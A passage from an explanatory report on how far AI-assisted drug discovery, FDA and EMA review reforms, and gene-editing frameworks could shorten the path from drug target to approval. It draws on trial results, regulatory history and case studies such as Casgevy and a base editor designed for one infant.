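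Two large phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients, also succeeded. A third, with 606 patients, compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, a Bristol Myers Squibb drug which targets the same site on TYK2. After 16 weeks, 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). The most common side effects across the phase 3 trials were colds, other respiratory infections and acne. The FDA is due to decide whether to approve zasocitinib in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

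The zasocitinib results are the strongest trial evidence so far that computer-aided design can produce a better drug. But the idea that made the drug possible came from experiments at a rival company, not from simulation. That company's own drug reached patients in 2022, more than four years before zasocitinib could.

### Candidates that failed

In January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma announced that DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, would be the first AI-designed molecule to enter human trials. They said the early research had taken less than 12 months instead of the usual four and a half years. Sumitomo later dropped the drug because the phase 1 results did not meet the company's criteria.

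BenevolentAI used AI to identify the targets for BEN-2293, a topical eczema treatment. In April 2023, the company reported results from a phase 2a trial with 91 patients. The drug was safe, but it relieved itching and inflammation no better than a placebo.

The American company Recursion instead used software to compare images of diseased and healthy cells, and found that an existing compound, REC-994, made the diseased cells look more normal. The disease was cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of weak blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. In a year-long phase 2 trial with 62 patients, the drug appeared safe, and brain scans suggested a possible benefit at the higher dose. Longer follow-up did not confirm it, and Recursion ended the programme in May 2025. Rentosertib's early results come from a trial of about the same size, so its apparent benefit could disappear too.

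Three well-known failures are not enough to estimate a failure rate. But BEN-2293 and REC-994 were both safe enough to continue and did not clearly help patients, which fits the pattern in IQVIA's data. AI had helped connect each drug with its disease, the step where a better understanding of biology should matter most.

### Discoveries by general-purpose models

None of these drugs came from the general-purpose AI models of 2026. Insilico identified TNIK as a target in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, and Nimbus chose TYK2 in 2011. Trials take so long that their results always reflect tools from several years earlier, so those results are weak evidence of how well current models, let alone transformative AI, could choose targets.

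Newer models have begun to contribute to basic biology. In September 2026 Mion reported that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may edit genes in a new way. If it works as an editor, it would be the kind of general tool that Amodei credits with much of biology's progress. Before it could be used in patients, scientists would need to show that it can change a chosen stretch of DNA in human cells, that it rarely changes the wrong one, and that doctors can deliver it to the right tissue. CRISPR took 11 years to go from a programmable editor to the first approved treatment.

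An earlier example suggests how much time such models might save. In 2025 Google's AI co-scientist, a system built on its Gemini models, spent two days working on how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its leading hypothesis matched one that a group at Imperial College London had reached after years of work and had not yet published. The system could draw on an earlier paper from the group that contained part of the answer. The group had also already done the experiments needed to show that this hypothesis, one of several promising ones, was right.

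### How many years AI saved

| | Rentosertib | Zasocitinib |
|---|---|---|
| Target chosen | End of 2019 | Autumn 2011 |
| Time to design the final candidate | About 18 months | Under two years, after a change of approach |
| Ready for human trials | About 30 months after the project began | November 2019 |
| Phase 2 | 2023–2024, 71 patients | 2021–2022, 259 patients |
| Phase 3 | 2026–2029 (planned), 320 patients | 2023–2026, about 2,400 patients |
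| Approval | September 2030 (company's hope) | US decision due March 2027 |
| Target to approval | Nearly 11 years | About 15.5 years |
| Time that software probably saved | 1 to 3.5 years | Up to about 3 years |

Insilico saved time on rentosertib between choosing the target and choosing the drug candidate. The company puts the usual time for this work at 2.5 to 4 years, and *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts it at 3 to 5. This stage took 18 months for rentosertib, which is 1 to 3.5 years less, so the whole path to approval would be roughly 10 to 25 percent shorter. The saving could be larger if nobody would otherwise have tried blocking TNIK in this disease for many years. If the drug fails in phase 3, it won't have saved patients any time.

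Simulations probably saved zasocitinib's designers a similar amount of time once they knew which site to aim at. But the drug will take as long to get from target to approval as the conventional 15.5-year programme described earlier. It spent eight years in the laboratory instead of the conventional five, partly because the designers began with the wrong site. Its trials and review will take a little over seven years if the FDA decides on time, about three years less than average.

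The trials were faster partly because they tested a drug for psoriasis. The disease is common, the drug works within weeks, and a doctor can see the result by looking at the skin. The drug's strong effect, for which its designers deserve some credit, also made the benefit easy to detect.

Industry estimates of the laboratory savings are higher, but most of the development time would remain. Axios reports that in a survey of 80 industry leaders and insiders by the investment bank TD Cowen, AI cut the time and cost of work before human trials by as much as 70 percent. A 70 percent cut in time would shorten the conventional programme by three and a half years, to twelve, and trials and regulatory review would take up ten and a half of those.

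## How long approval takes, and how far it has been shortened

Trials and review take ten and a half years for a typical drug, but the regulator's review takes only about one of those years. Most of the rest goes to collecting the evidence the application must contain. People who blame regulators for slow cures may mean the review or the trials. An agency can shorten its review by hiring staff or using better software, but it can shorten the trials only by accepting less evidence or a different kind.

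### The review itself

The FDA aims to decide on a new drug within 12 months of receiving the application, or within 8 months under priority review, which is reserved for drugs that could greatly improve the treatment of a serious disease. EMA has 210 days to assess an application, or 150 under accelerated assessment, but it stops the clock while the company answers questions. These pauses averaged 159 days in 2025, down from 205 in 2022, according to EMA's *Key achievements in 2025*. Once EMA finishes, the European Commission has up to 67 days to decide.

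The median review time for new drugs approved in 2024 was 356 days in the United States, 430 in the EU and 290 in Japan (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Japan’s PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs*). The table compares review times with the conventional programme described earlier, which takes 15.5 years from the start of laboratory work to approval.

| Type of review | Time from application to approval | Share of a 15.5-year programme |
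|---|---|---|
| FDA, standard | 12 months (target) | 6% |
| FDA, priority | 8 months (target) | 4% |
| EU, all types | 14 months (median, 2024) | 8% |

In the late 1980s, the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug. A 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines, and by the end of the decade the typical review took about a year. According to RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025*, the agency met its deadlines 96 percent of the time that year, and it approved 85 percent of the new drugs that won approval without first sending the application back.

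Cutting a 12-month review to two months would shorten the conventional programme only from 15.5 years to 14.7. The saving would matter more if the other stages were faster. With a much faster laboratory and merged trials, the programme would take 7.1 years, and a 12-month review would be 14 percent of that. If a drug could go from start to finish in a year, as Amodei suggests, a 12-month review would take the whole year.

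### Why companies must prove that a drug works

Until 1962, American companies had to show only that a drug was safe. Under a 1938 law, they could start selling it 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. They could also test an unapproved drug on patients without asking the agency first.

Thalidomide changed this. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies, most often missing or shortened limbs. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better safety data and never approved the drug, but its American distributor had sent samples to more than 1,000 doctors.

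Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris amendments. Companies now needed the FDA's permission to begin human trials and its explicit approval to sell a drug. They also had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug worked, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Because the law used the plural, the FDA normally asked for two such trials.

The thalidomide scandal was about safety, but it led Congress to require proof that drugs work. Senator Estes Kefauver had wanted this requirement before the scandal, and the scandal gave him the votes to pass it. There was also a medical reason for it, since nobody can judge whether a side effect is acceptable without knowing how much the drug helps. When the FDA applied the new standard to drugs it had cleared since 1938, it judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

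The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 41 a year before the law to 16 afterwards. His critics replied that the fall began before 1962 and also happened in other countries without such a law.

Repealing the duty today would let companies sell drugs years earlier, but doctors would not know which ones work. Only about 7 percent of programmes that enter human trials end in approval, so most of the extra drugs would be useless or harmful. The case for keeping the duty would weaken if AI-designed drugs nearly always worked, but regulators could learn that only by testing many of them.

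### HIV and the use of early signs

The AIDS epidemic put the 1962 system under great pressure, because most patients died within a year or two of diagnosis. Still, the first effective drug, AZT, passed through it quickly. A chemist had made AZT in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment. In 1985 scientists found that it blocked HIV in the laboratory, and the first patient received it that July.

A trial of AZT in 282 patients began in February 1986. By September, 19 of the 137 people taking a placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 taking AZT. The researchers stopped the trial and offered everyone the drug. The FDA approved it in March 1987, 20 months after a patient first took it.

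Later HIV drugs were harder to test because fewer patients died quickly once they had AZT, so a trial that counted deaths would have taken years. Activists, who had blocked the entrance to the FDA's headquarters in 1988, demanded that patients get promising drugs sooner. In 1992 the agency created accelerated approval. It lets a company win approval by showing that a drug improves a surrogate endpoint (a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters), if that measurement is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm that patients do better.

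The first surrogate for HIV was the number of CD4 cells, immune cells that the virus destroys. A drug can raise this number within weeks. In 1996 the FDA approved indinavir, one of the drugs that made HIV treatable, after a 42-day review.

But CD4 counts could be misleading. In a European trial called Concorde, doctors gave AZT to some people with HIV before they had symptoms and made others wait. The early group had higher CD4 counts, yet after three years 8 percent of them had died, compared with 6 percent of those who waited. The difference could have been chance, but the higher counts had not brought the benefit doctors expected. Researchers later found that the amount of virus in the blood was a better surrogate.

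### How COVID-19 vaccines took eleven months

The COVID-19 vaccines show how fast development can go when almost every condition is favourable.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists have published the virus's genetic sequence |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle on a vaccine design |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
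| 23 April | The first volunteer receives Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine |
| 27 July | Phase 3 trials of both vaccines begin |
| 9 and 16 November | Pfizer, then Moderna, announces first results |
| 20 and 30 November | The two companies apply to the FDA |
| 2 December | The UK authorises the Pfizer vaccine |
| 11 and 18 December | The FDA authorises the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines |

Designing the Moderna vaccine took about two days, thanks to decades of earlier research on mRNA and related viruses. A superintelligent designer could therefore have saved about two days of the eleven months it took to develop and authorize the vaccine.

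Companies saved most of the time by overlapping steps they usually take one after another. They ran some animal studies alongside the first human trials and began phase 3 while researchers were still following the phase 1 volunteers. Factories made millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and European regulators reviewed the data in instalments.

Companies normally avoid this because a failure in one step wastes everything they have spent on the next. The US government removed much of that risk through Operation Warp Speed, which spent roughly $18 billion and supported six vaccines in the expectation that some would fail. It paid for Moderna's large trial and promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised the vaccine. The Moderna and Pfizer trials also had the money for enough clinics to enrol more than 70,000 people in total within months.

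These trials could finish within months because the pandemic was infecting so many people, which funding alone could not have brought about. If the virus had been a tenth as common, researchers would have needed ten times as many volunteers or about ten times as long to count as many cases. Trials of vaccines for Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects, ran into this problem. By the time companies had candidate vaccines, the epidemic had faded and too few people were catching the virus to test whether the vaccines worked.

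Most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks, so even in 2020 the FDA still required companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose, however good the vaccine was.

### What the United States changed in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which would get a drug a decision in one or two months. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, reviewers look at parts of the application as they arrive, then discuss the application with senior officials in a panel modelled on the meetings where hospital specialists plan a cancer patient's treatment. The legal standard of evidence stays the same.

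The first reviews were fast, though not always as fast as Makary claimed. He said the agency had approved a combination treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in 55 days and the lung cancer drug Hernexeos in 44. Eglovitch (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that Makary counted from when the FDA accepted the applications. The reviews took 90 and 104 days from submission. A higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy took 54 days from submission, but the agency already knew that drug well.

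By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual (McGovern 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). They include enlicitide, a pill that blocks the PCSK9 protein and so mimics the protective gene variant described earlier. The vouchers do not account for all of the time saved. CSPI (2026), an American consumer group that opposes them, found that at least nine of the 22 drugs were already in another fast-track or special programme.

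The programme may not last. Reuters reported that the FDA has shelved it, according to McGovern, but the health department denies this. No company has received a new voucher since Makary resigned in May 2026. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who succeeded him, told Congress that the document announcing the vouchers was not official policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*). Diamantas has now resigned too, and Sara Brenner is taking over as acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

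Vouchers also do not show that the FDA could review every drug in two months. CSPI cites a news report that the agency's dermatology division had to work exclusively on one voucher drug and still asked for more time. The FDA had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). If AI raised the success rate of new drugs to 50 percent, the agency would have over seven times as many drugs to approve each year. It could hardly review them all without having AI do much of the reading.

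In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, an AI assistant that summarises documents for staff, although some employees told CNN that it made up studies. It has had no visible effect on speed so far. Median review times in 2025 again matched the official deadlines, according to Pink Sheet. Reviewers with a deadline have little reason to finish early, so these times reflect how the FDA schedules its work more than what AI could do.

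### One trial instead of two

In February 2026 the FDA also announced that it would normally ask for one pivotal trial, meaning a trial large and careful enough to support approval, plus other evidence that the drug works. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, explain the old two-trial rule by calculating that a drug that does nothing has about a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck, but only a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. They argue that biologists now understand how drugs work well enough to replace much of the assurance that the second trial gave.

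The change is smaller than it sounds, because Congress had allowed approvals based on one trial since 1997, and more than half of the new medicines approved in 2020 had only one, as BioPharma Dive notes. It should also save more money than time. Companies often run their two phase 3 trials side by side, so dropping one reduces the number of volunteers needed by hundreds or thousands but saves little time.

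A less noticed part of the policy could matter more for AI. In June 2026 the FDA published draft guidance under which the strength of evidence it asks for depends on how likely the drug seemed, before the trial, to work, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The table shows why this makes sense, assuming each trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that works and a 2.5 percent chance of passing one that doesn't.

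| Chance beforehand that the drug works | Successful drugs that are useless, after one trial | After two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

If an AI system had picked many drugs and nine out of ten had worked, one successful trial of its next drug would be more convincing than one successful trial of an ordinary drug is now. Regulators could even accept a smaller trial, though it would still need enough patients to look for side effects. The system would first have to build that record in ordinary trials.

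### The cost of speed and the cost of delay

Accelerated approval is the best-documented example of the drawbacks of approving drugs faster. In 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported on 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. More than five years after approval, the FDA had converted 63 percent to full approval, and 22 percent had been withdrawn. Only 43 percent had a confirmatory trial showing that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

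Mistaken approvals can also take years to reverse. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A larger trial showed in 2019 that it did not work, but the agency did not withdraw its approval until 2023. Congress has given the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

The fiercest dispute was over aducanumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. A later analysis found that a high dose had slowed decline by 22 percent in one trial and not at all in the other. None of the FDA's outside advisers thought this was enough evidence that the drug worked. The agency approved it anyway in June 2021, using the fall in amyloid as a surrogate,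 and three advisers resigned. Brain scans had shown swelling or small bleeds in about 40 percent of patients on the high dose. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, mostly refused to pay for the drug, and Biogen dropped it in 2024.

Lecanemab, a similar antibody, later slowed decline by 27 percent in an 18-month trial of about 1,800 people. Removing amyloid may therefore help a little, but patients can keep getting steadily worse even after a drug clears much of it. This is a reason for caution about forecasts that brain scans will replace long Alzheimer's trials.

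Delay also leads to deaths, but the victims are harder to identify because nobody knows which patients an unapproved drug would have saved. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews that followed the 1992 law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by giving patients earlier access to drugs. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than about 56,000 years of life, even when they attributed all of it to the faster reviews. These reviews were faster mainly because the FDA had more staff, so the result does not support approving drugs on weaker evidence.

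Regulators should adjust how much evidence they demand to the disease. The economist Andrew Lo and two colleagues calculated which standard would do the least total harm, weighing the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they would accept a 24 to 28 percent chance of approving a useless drug, compared with 2.5 percent today. For prostate cancer, which men often survive for many years, they would be stricter than the FDA.

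If a treatment were as good as the ones AI optimists expect, even a short delay would mean many more deaths. Suppose a drug in general use prevented a tenth of natural deaths, about 5.7 million a year. If regulators approved it ten months sooner and every later step also came ten months sooner, it would prevent about 4.8 million more deaths. But if regulators approved a drug for billions of healthy people and discovered a slow side effect only years later, the harm could be on a similar scale.

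### Competition between countries

A company that dislikes one country's rules can start its trials elsewhere. In the United States, it must wait up to 30 days to start a trial after sending its plans to the FDA. In Australia, most early trials don't have this wait, and a small company can get back up to 43.5 percent of its research spending from the government. In China, hospital doctors can begin small trials of some experimental treatments with their hospital's approval, before a company applies to the national regulator.

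China has gained the most. *Advancing Innovation in Early-Stage Clinical Trials* (Hwang, 2026) reports that, of the early cancer trials run in the United States, the EU and China, the American and European share fell from nearly 90 percent in 2015 to about half by 2023. The share fell because Chinese trials multiplied, while the number of American and European trials did not drop. Teslo adds that Chinese biotech companies now account for more than half of the licensing deals that large Western drug companies make, up from none a decade ago.

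This competition has pushed the FDA to propose a pilot programme, announced in June 2026, in which approved research institutions would help review plans for first human trials. Hwang supports considering it but wants safeguards, because first trials can go badly wrong. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London had a catastrophic immune reaction within 90 minutes of a single dose of an antibody. Four children died in a gene therapy trial in 2020. Both treatments had passed extensive laboratory and animal tests.

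A faster start saves months rather than years, and some of that time can be lost later. In 2022 the FDA's advisers voted against a cancer drug partly because its main trial was conducted only in China. Insilico's phase 3 trial of rentosertib, also entirely in China, could meet the same objection in the United States. The FDA took 12 months to review cancer drugs of Chinese origin, compared with 7 for others, although Hwang found that the Chinese drugs were more than twice as likely to provide a substantial benefit.

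Some places go further and let patients buy unproven drugs. Since 2025, Montana has allowed licensed clinics to offer drugs that have passed only phase 1. A dying patient might gain from this, but clinics that treat paying customers without a comparison group will not learn much about whether a drug works.

### The shortest route with a precedent

The best guide to how fast regulators would approve an exceptionally effective drug is how they have handled such drugs before. Prasad and Makary's example is imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer caused by one abnormal protein. In an early trial, it restored normal blood counts in 53 of 54 patients on the higher doses. The FDA approved it based on blood counts, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer, which they did.

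| Treatment | First human dose | First authorisation | Time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine | April 2020 | December 2020 | 7 months | Infections prevented |
| AZT, for AIDS | July 1985 | March 1987 | 20 months | Deaths prevented |
| Osimertinib, for a type of lung cancer | March 2013 | November 2015 | 32 months | Tumours shrank |
| Imatinib, for a type of leukaemia | June 1998 | May 2001 | 35 months | Blood counts returned to normal |

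These are among the fastest cases in history, and each had a feature that many diseases lack. The COVID-19 trials took place during a widespread epidemic, the AIDS patients were dying within months, and doctors could see the cancers respond within weeks. A reasonable estimate for a very effective drug against a disease like these is one and a half to three years from first dose to approval. Of these cases, only the vaccine fits Amodei's figure of about a year.

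For slower diseases, the time depends on whether regulators accept a surrogate measure, as they do for heart disease. The FDA approved enlicitide for lowering LDL cholesterol, which decades of trials have linked to heart attacks, and Merck is counting heart attacks in a separate trial of more than 14,000 people. Under international guidelines for drugs taken long-term, companies should treat about 1,500 people in all, including at least 100 for a full year. Three months for the first safety tests, six to recruit patients, twelve to treat them and two for review add up to just under two years. No ordinary programme runs this smoothly, and regulators would probably want far more patients before healthy people took the drug, so three or four years is more realistic.

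There is no accepted surrogate for preventing Alzheimer's disease or slowing ageing, so treatments for these purposes can't use this route, and testing prevention in middle-aged people could take decades. Getting a surrogate accepted can also take years, as it did with bone density. Much of that work is collecting measurements and following patients, which researchers could do before transformative AI arrives.

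## Gene editing and the treatment of inherited disease

An ordinary drug trial needs hundreds of patients, but many inherited diseases affect fewer people than that worldwide. Most also have no approved treatment. Gene editing offers a way to treat groups of these diseases together, because scientists can often redirect an editor from one mutation to another by changing a small part of it.

### The size of the task

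In 2020 Stéphanie Nguengang Wakap and colleagues analysed the 6,172 rare diseases listed in Orphanet, a European database, and found that about 72 percent, or roughly 4,400, were genetic. Catalogues that divide diseases more finely contain about 7,000 genetic ones. Between 263 and 446 million people, or 3.5 to 5.9 percent of the world's population, have a rare disease at any one time, and most of them probably have a genetic one.

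American law has rewarded companies for developing drugs for rare diseases since 1983. Lewis Fermaglich and Kathleen Miller of the FDA found that the agency approved such drugs for 392 diseases in the first 40 years. That is about 6 percent of all rare diseases, at a rate of about ten diseases a year. The table shows how long it would take to develop treatments for the remaining genetic diseases, assuming that about 6 percent already have one.

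| Diseases gaining a first treatment each year | If there are 4,400 genetic diseases | If there are 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (average for the first 40 years) | 410 years | 660 years |
| 30 | 140 years | 220 years |
| 100 (ten times the average) | 41 years | 66 years |

Even with Amodei's tenfold speed-up, developing a separate drug for each disease would take decades. The actual outlook is somewhat worse, because many of the 392 diseases are cancers or infections and many of the drugs only ease symptoms.

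Most patients could be treated long before there are treatments for most diseases. In Orphanet, 149 of the more common diseases account for about 80 percent of patients, while 85 percent of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million. If companies developed treatments for ten diseases a year, they could cover those 149 in about 15 years. Thousands of very rare diseases would remain, too many to develop treatments for one at a time.

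### One gene or many

Sickle cell disease, cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease each come from faults in a single gene, which gives gene editing one clear target. A child develops sickle cell disease or cystic fibrosis only if they inherit a faulty copy from each parent, but one faulty copy is enough to cause Huntington's.

Type 2 diabetes and most heart disease run in families because hundreds of variants each raise the risk slightly. Correcting one of them would do almost nothing, and no existing method can correct hundreds at once in billions of cells.

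An editor might still prevent a common disease by copying a variant that protects people. People born without a working *ANGPTL3* gene have unusually low cholesterol, and the company CRISPR Therapeutics is testing an editor, CTX310, that disables this gene in the liver. CRISPR Therapeutics (2025) reported that the highest dose roughly halved LDL cholesterol in a phase 1 trial. By August 2026 the company had also started a phase 1 trial of an editor for high blood pressure that ordinary drugs don't control (CRISPR Therapeutics, 2026). One infusion could replace decades of pills, which many patients stop taking. But patients can't undo an edit, so regulators will probably want long follow-up before large numbers of fairly healthy people receive one.

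### How the methods work

The oldest method, gene replacement, adds a working copy of a gene and leaves the faulty one in place. Scientists remove a virus's own genes, put the working copy inside, and let the virus carry it into the patient's cells. This can work when the body is missing a protein, but it does not help when the faulty gene makes a harmful one, as in Huntington's disease. With the most widely used virus, the new copy stays separate from the cell's chromosomes, so it gets diluted if the cells keep dividing.

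CRISPR changes the gene itself. A short piece of RNA, called the guide, matches about 20 letters of the patient's DNA and leads a protein named Cas9 to that spot. Cas9 cuts both strands. The cell rejoins the ends but usually loses or adds a few letters, which disables the gene. To correct the gene instead, scientists must also supply a template for the repair, and most cells rarely use it. The cut can also cause a cell to lose or rearrange part of a chromosome.

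Base editing, which David Liu's laboratory at Harvard introduced in 2016, avoids cutting both strands of the DNA. The guide leads a weakened Cas9 to its target, and an attached enzyme chemically turns one DNA letter into another. One type of base editor changes A to G, which could reverse about half of the known single-letter mutations that cause disease. A base editor can't replace a long piece of missing DNA. Prime editing, a newer method, can rewrite short stretches, and the first patient received it in 2025.

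### The first approved CRISPR treatment

Roughly 8 million people have sickle cell disease, most of them in Africa and about 100,000 in the United States. A mutation in the gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, bends red blood cells into a sickle shape. These cells block small blood vessels, causing attacks of extreme pain and gradually damaging organs.

Casgevy, from Vertex and CRISPR Therapeutics, treats sickle cell disease without correcting the mutation that causes it. Before birth, people make fetal haemoglobin, which a genetic switch turns off during infancy. Casgevy uses CRISPR to cut that switch in the patient's blood stem cells, which then produce red cells containing fetal haemoglobin. This keeps the red cells from sickling (FDA, 2026).

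The first sickle cell patient, Victoria Gray, received her edited cells in July 2019. Britain authorised the treatment, Casgevy, in November 2023, and the United States did so the following month. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients with enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. Younger children seem to benefit as well. AABB's *Gene Therapy May Be Effective for Younger Pediatric Patients With SCD, TDT* (2025) reports on a trial in which 11 children aged 5 to 11 received Casgevy. All four with enough follow-up had gone a year without a crisis. In July 2026 the FDA extended its approval to children as young as two. Britain has extended its own to children as young as five, and the National Health Service in England will pay for it, according to *Vertex wins MHRA backing for wider Casgevy use* (Pinching, 2026).

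Only 64 patients received Casgevy in 2025, including some with beta thalassaemia, a related blood disorder, according to BioSpace's *Sickle Cell Gene Therapies Casgevy and Lyfgenia Still Lacking Traction*. That brought the total to about 70 two years after approval. Sales reached $99 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly six times the figure a year earlier, according to The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics posts $99m CASGEVY quarter as pipeline advances* (2026). At the list price of $2.2 million, that would pay for about 45 patients. Vertex estimated at launch that 16,000 Americans with severe sickle cell disease might be eligible, and treating that many at 45 a quarter would take almost 90 years.

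The price is only part of the explanation. Doctors must first collect stem cells from the patient's blood and send them to a factory for editing. Specialists told STAT that they often could not collect enough cells (*Vertex’s CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease hits unexpected roadblock*). The patient then has chemotherapy, which can cause infertility, to clear the old stem cells from the bone marrow, and typically spends more than a month in hospital. Gray told an industry meeting that some doctors discourage patients from trying gene therapy.

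The chemotherapy puts many people off bone marrow transplants, which can also cure sickle cell disease when the donor is a matched brother or sister. Around 15,000 Americans with the disease have such a donor, but BioSpace cites an estimate that only 1,000 to 2,000 get a transplant. Gene replacement has spread slowly too. By December 2025, only 80 people had received Zynteglo, a beta thalassaemia treatment that the FDA approved in 2022, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025).

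Designing guide RNAs faster would not have helped any of these patients much. An editor that reached stem cells inside the body would remove the need for a cell factory and chemotherapy, which would help a great deal. The biotech company Tessera is developing one for sickle cell disease with $50 million from the Gates Foundation.

### An editor made for one child

KJ Muldoon was born in Philadelphia in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency, which affects about one baby in 1.3 million. His liver could not turn ammonia, a waste product of protein, into harmless urea. Ammonia that builds up in the blood can quickly damage the brain, and about half of babies with the disease die in early infancy. A liver transplant can cure it, but KJ was too small and too ill for one.

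Two doctors, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and Kiran Musunuru of the University of Pennsylvania, had already been working on base editors for similar diseases. A DNA test showed that a single wrong letter in one of KJ's two faulty copies of the gene cut the enzyme short. Their team put the same mutation into cells, compared editors and guides, and chose a pair that changed the letter back. They tested it in mice with KJ's mutation and checked its safety in monkeys. Companies made the RNA for the editor and the tiny fatty particles that would carry it to his liver. The FDA gave permission to treat him within a week of the application, about six months after the DNA test.

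KJ received a low first dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in February 2025, and larger doses in March and April. In the seven weeks after the first infusion, he ate more protein and his doctors halved the dose of the drug that removed nitrogen from his body. He also got through viral infections, which can cause a dangerous rise in ammonia, and had no serious side effects. He went home in June after 307 days in hospital, and by the end of the year he was learning to walk.

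The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) calls the baby cured, which goes beyond the published evidence. He still needed medicine, and his doctors did not take a liver sample, so they do not know what share of his liver cells the editor corrected. They also had no untreated twin to compare him with. But he tolerated more protein on less medicine, which babies with this disease do not normally do, so the editor very probably worked.

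KJ's case also shows how little time AI could save on a disease with a known mutation. Finding the target took one DNA test. An AI could have picked the guide in hours and predicted some of the unintended edits, but the team would still have needed to make the editor and test it in living cells and animals. The work took six months, far less than any drug programme described so far. For diseases like KJ's, the harder problem is repeating that work for thousands of other children.

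### Why the next child is so difficult

According to Teslo, KJ's doctors have the science they need to treat the next child, but manufacturing costs, due partly to regulation, make this difficult. A factory must make each new guide to the standards for human medicines and test the batch for purity and strength, which costs almost as much for one patient as for a hundred. Several companies donated or discounted their work for KJ, but they will not do so for every patient. Musunuru estimated that the treatment cost about as much as a liver transplant, or roughly $800,000.

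Each guide also needs its own safety tests, because a guide for one gene may match a similar stretch of DNA elsewhere. According to Goodwin's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Safety Testing for Gene Editing Therapies* (2026), the FDA proposed in April 2026 that developers look for unintended edits, check whether chromosomes stay intact, and allow for genetic differences between people. A participant in a trial of another liver-editing treatment, made by the company Intellia, died in 2025 after severe liver damage. AI could do much of the analysis and might eventually predict the results well enough to replace some tests.

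Suppose a full programme costs $100 million and each new version costs $10 million. A new version would cost $50,000 per patient if it treated 200 people, but $10 million for a mutation with one known patient. Each version therefore has to cost much less than a tenth of a full programme before companies can afford to treat the rarest mutations.

### The plausible mechanism route

KJ's treatment had permission for one patient only. In late 2025 the FDA's leaders proposed a way to approve such treatments for sale, in an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as Faegre Drinker's *FDA Publishes Long Awaited Draft Guidance on Plausible Mechanism Framework* recounts. The details appeared in February 2026 in FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). A developer would have to:

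- identify the exact fault that causes the disease;
- aim the treatment at that fault or at the process it directly disturbs;
- know how the disease normally progresses without treatment;
- confirm that the treatment reached or edited its target;
- show that patients got better, or that the disease took a clearly milder course.

Researchers compare treated patients with the known course of the untreated disease instead of with the usual comparison group. If nearly every untreated child loses the ability to swallow by age two but five treated children do not, chance is an unlikely explanation. The method works less well for a disease that varies greatly between patients or gets worse slowly. The FDA expects to accept one small trial plus other supporting evidence. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* emphasises that the agency has not lowered the legal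 standard or created a new approval pathway.

The FDA went further in October 2026 with draft guidance on gene editors. Until now, each version of an editor has been a separate product that needs its own application. Under the draft, a developer could define in advance which parts may vary, such as the guide, and get one licence for all the versions. It could then add a guide for another mutation using laboratory tests and existing patient data, often without a new trial. Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, describes the guidance as a framework for patients who have the same disease but need different treatments.

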